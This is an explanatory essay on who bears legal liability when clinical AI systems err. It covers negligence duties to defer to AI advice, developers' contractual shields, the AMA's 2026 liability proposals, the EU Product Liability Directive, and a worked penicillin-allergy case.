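1. Negligence law asks whether a decision was reasonable in the circumstances, and a reasonable decision can turn out to be wrong.
2. A system's average accuracy does not establish how reliable it is for this patient. It may do worse on people who were scarce in its training data, such as ethnic minorities or patients with rare conditions.
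3. Nor does it establish that the system is better than this doctor, who may be better than average.
4. A doctor can weigh the system's advice sensibly only if she knows beforehand what it was tested on, and can see afterwards, in clinical terms, why it gave this answer.
5. A duty to follow the advice can therefore arise only if the system has regulatory approval, suits the patient, has the backing of a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance for England), and produces output that a doctor can interpret.

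Even when a system meets all these conditions, the doctor may still reject its advice, but she should expect to explain why. Berz does not accept "mere unease" as a reason not to use an endorsed tool, and wants evidence, such as a known bias in the training data. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations.

A doctor can also be negligent by following a program's advice. Berz imagines a program that fails to flag a brain tumour, so the doctor stops investigating until it is too late to treat it. If NICE had endorsed the program, relying on it would normally be reasonable, but not if the doctor used it on a kind of patient it was not built for or ignored findings that contradicted it. When a mistake could be fatal and the program's answer comes with no understandable reason, the doctor may have to check with conventional tests. The doctor may also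 have to warn a patient beforehand if she knows the program is less reliable for people like them.

### The case for requiring deference

Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz cites, predicted in 2019 that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require its use in some areas. Their prediction leaves open whether such a rule would be good. One argument for the rule is that it would help patients whom doctors would otherwise misdiagnose. Suppose 1,000 people have a tumour, and doctors would miss 100 of these cases while an opaque program would miss 50. If every doctor ignores the program because it is opaque, 50 more people get a late diagnosis.

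An American judge, Learned Hand, gave a formula that makes this argument sharper. A person is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of that harm. Once a hospital has installed the program, following its advice costs the doctor almost nothing, so even a small reduction in risk would seem to make refusal careless. (English courts weigh similar factors without the formula.)

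Berz replies that nobody can fill in *P* for an individual patient when the program is opaque. But the same argument would count against ordinary prescribing, because doctors rarely know the individual probability for any treatment and prescribe drugs based on average results in similar patients. Berz answers that drug regulators require clearly defined evidence of safety and efficacy, while the approval process for medical AI does not yet give doctors the same assurance. This is a good reason to be cautious now and to demand better trials, but it doesn't show that doctors also need an explanation for each output.

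The point about individual doctors has a similar weakness. It helps doctors who are better than the machine, but few know whether they are, because hospitals seldom count each doctor's missed diagnoses. For a doctor who is worse than average, the comparison strengthens the case for deferring to the machine.

Explanations are most useful when the doctor knows something that the program doesn't. A doctor who knows that her patient no longer has a gallbladder, as in the Decision2Care example, should overrule a program that diagnoses an inflamed one, and no court would blame her. But if she and the program have looked at the same scan, and the program has done better than doctors in good trials on similar patients, she needs more than her own impression to justify overruling it. Berz suggests sending serious disagreements to a second doctor, which would be sensible when there is time.

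Berz would also expect doctors to use a system that a professional body had endorsed and that they could interpret, so the disagreement is mainly over what counts as proof and who decides. Berz seems right that a professional body should decide, since a doctor on a night shift can't evaluate a model's validation data. But requiring an interpretable output seems too strict for a system with strong trial evidence.

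Berz's article covers programs that find patterns in medical data and leaves out generative AI. Language models such as the one behind AI Consult are harder to fit into this framework because their explanations can be unreliable.

A duty to use AI could also develop without official endorsement. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, says in Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) that this depends on how widely doctors use the technology. A doctor who doesn't use AI commits no breach when few others use it, but the standard of care can change if most of a specialty relies on it. Simon expects this to happen gradually and in some specialties before others.

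### When the records are missing

A patient can rarely prove any of this without the hospital's records. Berz argues that a court may draw conclusions against a hospital that failed to keep them. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had not carried out legally required noise assessments, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), a call log was missing but nobody had a duty to keep it, and the court drew no such conclusion.

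On the surgical ward, the important records would be those of the alert, the data behind it, and the doctor's response. If the hospital had a duty to keep these records and deleted them, a judge might be more willing to accept the family's account, but the family would still have the burden of proof. They couldn't argue that the mistake alone is evidence of negligence, because even a well-tested program produces some false alarms and misses some cases.

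The EU AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Many patients take longer than that to find out that software was involved in their care.

### How developers avoid paying

American patients can also sue the company that made a product, but in medicine the *learned intermediary doctrine* often protects the manufacturer. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Physicians Practice that a device manufacturer can typically fulfil its duty to warn by informing the physician. The physician, as the learned intermediary, must then interpret the information and pass it on to the patient.

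The doctrine makes sense for a drug with a known side effect, because the patient can't be expected to assess a technical warning and the doctor knows whether the risk matters for that patient. It works less well for AI, because the doctor may not get the information she needs. Gerke points out that there are no labelling standards designed for AI devices, so users may never learn, for example, what data the developer used to train the system.

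If the developer of the ward's program had clearly warned doctors that the program did not read allergies recorded elsewhere, a court might decide that the developer had met its duty to warn and that the doctor should have asked the patient. If the developer knew about the gap and did not tell doctors, as in the version with the careless product manager, the doctrine should not protect it, because the doctor had no warning to pass on. At A3, no doctor considers the order before it goes to the pharmacy, so it is hard to see who the intermediary would be.

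Contracts can protect the developer further. A contract may state that the doctor makes all final medical decisions, cap the amount the developer can owe, or include an *indemnity clause*, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and orders the developer to pay 40% and the hospital 60%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it must also cover the developer's $400,000. The patient still gets $1 million, but the developer loses nothing, even though it is the party that could fix the program.

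Licence terms about who makes final decisions can affect patients directly. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The software developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Doctors employed by a hospital may never have seen the agreement that makes them responsible.

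As a result, doctors carry most of the risk. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, told Physicians Practice that this is because they make the clinical decision and sign the record. An article in *Future Healthcare Journal* (2024) calls them potential "liability sinks", much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone. However, in six focus groups that Gerke ran with American and European surgeons, participants were very sceptical of holding a manufacturer liable without a clear defect, though some wanted shared accountability when a surgeon had followed the AI's output properly.

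Manufacturers may still face more lawsuits. Simon expects many claims over AI devices that reach the American market through the 510(k) process, which usually requires no clinical data. Simon also advises medical practices to ask a developer, before buying its system, whether it will pay for a doctor's defence if the system goes wrong.

### The American Medical Association's framework

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, published its own liability framework for clinical AI, which it presents as a call for clear accountability. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the framework builds on the association's recent guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI. It gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing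 harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to stand between the software and the patient when so much of its development and deployment is beyond their control. The framework also objects to the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

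The principle behind these proposals is that responsibility should fall on those who are able to know about a risk and reduce it. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that it should rest with whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. He had earlier told TechNation that this will often be the developer, the vendor, or the organisation that bought or installed the software.

On the surgical ward, the developer is best placed to know which records the program reads and how often the program is wrong, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. The AMA wants the law to make developers disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The hospital knows how many doctors are on duty at night and decides what the program may do without them. Srivastava would hold health systems responsible for vetting the tools, training staff, and setting policies on consent, documentation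 and oversight. The doctor can examine the patient and ask about allergies. Simon warns that doctors take a legal risk if they use a device outside its specified purpose.

The principle would not always favour doctors if it were applied consistently. The doctor who dismissed a correct alert without leaving her desk was best placed to discover the mistake, so she should bear most of the responsibility. The principle is also unclear when one party knows about a risk and another can remove it. In the allergy case, the developer's product manager knew about the missing records, while the hospital's chief medical officer could have required a doctor to approve each order. A court would have to decide how much each should pay.

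### The call for a liability shield

In November 2026 the AMA went further. Bettelheim reports that it called for federal and state laws to do three things:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance
- hold hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors responsible when they require the use of a particular product and it causes a harmful error.

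The proposed insurance and the rule about mandatory tools are easy to defend. A small developer may not have the money to pay a large award, and insurers would charge more for badly tested products, as Doctronic's insurer presumably would. A doctor's easiest way to avoid a tool's mistakes is not to use it, and an organisation that forces her to use the tool takes that option away.

The shield is more questionable because it depends heavily on the words "as intended". If the developer's instructions are to check the basis of every recommendation, a doctor who approves 40 of them in a busy shift has not used the product as intended, and the shield would not protect her. If the instructions are only to consider the advice, the shield might cover a doctor who approved everything unread. It could also encourage deference, since it would protect a doctor who followed the software but not one who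 overruled it.

The shield could also leave patients with nobody to sue. In a case like the one in Alabama, the licence agreement would protect the developer and the new law would protect the doctor. Legislators would need to make sure someone else is liable, and can pay, before they protect the doctor.

The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from these proposals. In its 2023 principles on AI, it had already promised to keep advocating for limits on physicians' liability, Medical Economics reported. Other organisations also tend to prefer that responsibility fall on someone else. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, arguing that they can't easily find faults in a "black box" themselves. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that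 add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position concerns regulation rather than compensation, but less monitoring would also leave patients with less evidence.

State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, have a different view. Principles from their national federation would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools, according to Ehrenfeld, who opposes them. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, also told Law360 that the federation's emphasis on physicians was surprising. He suggested that some liability should fall on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly, and pointed to developers too.

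Lawyers who represent patients have good reason to oppose shielding doctors from liability and to welcome compulsory insurance, since they can recover money only from someone who is both liable and able to pay. They would also want access to the developer's test results, which new European rules will give them in some cases.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new law counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

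Under the directive, a patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't need to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer remains liable for defects that come from its own later updates, and it can't use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person.

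The ward's program stopped reading outside allergy records after an update, so the patient would have a promising claim. She would proceed like this.

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the other hospital's allergy record and the order for penicillin.
2. She asks the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its tests of the update. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
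3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the program was defective. It does the same if she proves an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. If the program was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
5. If she still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely.

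The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

The directive also helps patients find a defendant. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can sue its importer or authorised representative. If she can't identify any responsible company in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month.

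A defect is harder to prove when a program simply gets an answer wrong. TREWS, for example, missed 18% of patients with sepsis. Missing one of them would not make such a program defective if people could not reasonably expect it to do better. The presumptions help a patient prove that a product was defective, but they do not make every wrong answer a defect.

The directive also does not cover careless doctors and hospitals, unless a hospital modifies the software so substantially that it counts as a manufacturer. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people prove fault-based claims, with its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients who sue a hospital over its use of AI must therefore rely on national law. Berz thinks an earlier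 European ruling on vaccine injuries supports letting courts accept circumstantial evidence when a hospital or developer has broken the AI Act's record-keeping rules.

The withdrawn proposal would have done less for cases where AI only gives advice. Its preamble claimed that when a person makes the final decision, these cases are no harder than ordinary negligence claims. Berz disagrees because a doctor may be unable to understand or question the AI's advice.

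### Who should pay for the order at 2:10

Suppose the hospital runs the program at A3. At 2:10 it orders penicillin for the woman on the ward, who is allergic and nearly dies. The doctor never saw the order. The hospital chose to allow automatic orders, and the developer knew that its update had cut off the program's access to outside allergy records. Her losses come to $900,000.

| Who is liable | Who pays | Who has reason to prevent a recurrence | Can the patient identify whom to sue? |
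|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | The doctor or her malpractice insurer | The doctor, who can't change the program | Yes, if the chart names the doctor on call |
| Hospital | The hospital or its insurer | The hospital, which can require approval of each order and test updates | Yes, she knows where she was treated |
| Developer | The developer or its insurer | The developer, which can correct the fault everywhere | Perhaps not, since she may not know that software placed the order |
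| Shared by control | The hospital and the developer, in proportion to what each controlled | Both | Only with help, because she must find out who controlled what |

There is little reason to make the doctor liable here. She was treating a cardiac arrest and could not have prevented the order, so a negligence claim against her should fail and the patient would get no compensation. A law that made her pay anyway would punish her for a decision other people made.

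Hospital liability is the simplest for the patient, and the hospital can return the program to A2 the same day. But the hospital can't repair the software, and if it bears the whole loss, the developer risks only its reputation. Developer liability encourages a repair that protects patients in every hospital, but it gives this hospital little reason to test the next update or find a second doctor for the night shift.

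Dividing liability according to control gives both the developer and the hospital a reason to act. Suppose a patient is awarded $900,000, and the court holds the developer 60% responsible, because it hid a known fault, and the hospital 40%. If each owes only its own share, as in some American states with comparative fault, and the developer is bankrupt and uninsured, the patient gets $360,000. If the law instead lets her collect the full award from the hospital, the hospital must try to recover $540,000 from the developer. That attempt will fail if the hospital has signed a clause indemnifying the developer.

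A combination of these arrangements would probably serve this patient best. The hospital would pay her first, because she can find it, and then recover the developer's share. Developers would have to carry insurance, and courts would not enforce indemnity clauses for faults that a developer knew about and concealed. The main burden would fall on small hospitals, which would have to pay quickly and then sue a large software company for its share.

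This would not help if the program had only warned the doctor and the patient had died of sepsis. Liability based on control would fall on the hospital, because the developer's alert worked and the hospital had only one doctor on call. But at 0.7 percentage points per hour of delay, a wait of seventy-five minutes adds less than one point to her risk of dying, so her family could not prove that the wait killed her, whichever party the law made liable.

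### Paying without proof of fault

Berz suggests that legislators might consider no-fault compensation or proportionate liability for particular kinds of cases where opaque systems make it infeasible to attribute harm to anyone.

A no-fault scheme pays injured patients from a fund whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand already compensates injuries from medical treatment this way. The patient in the allergy case would apply to the fund and would not have to find the developer. However, a careless developer pays no more than a careful one unless the fund charges higher contributions for products that cause more harm. A no-fault fund also normally requires proof that the treatment caused the injury, so it would not solve the family's problem with the delay.

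Proportionate liability often means dividing a loss among several parties by how much each contributed, but it can also mean making a party pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In the earlier example, 23 of every 100 patients who waited six hours died, three of them because of the delay. Under the second rule, the hospital would pay each of the 23 families 13% of the family's loss. The payments would add up to the full loss from three deaths, which is the harm the hospital caused, so the hospital would have a financial reason to shorten the wait.

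English courts allow claims based on an increased risk only in very narrow circumstances, and Berz thinks any broad change would probably need legislation. Such a change would also be expensive to run, because each family would need experts to estimate its percentage. If the delay was short, the experts' fees could easily exceed the payment.
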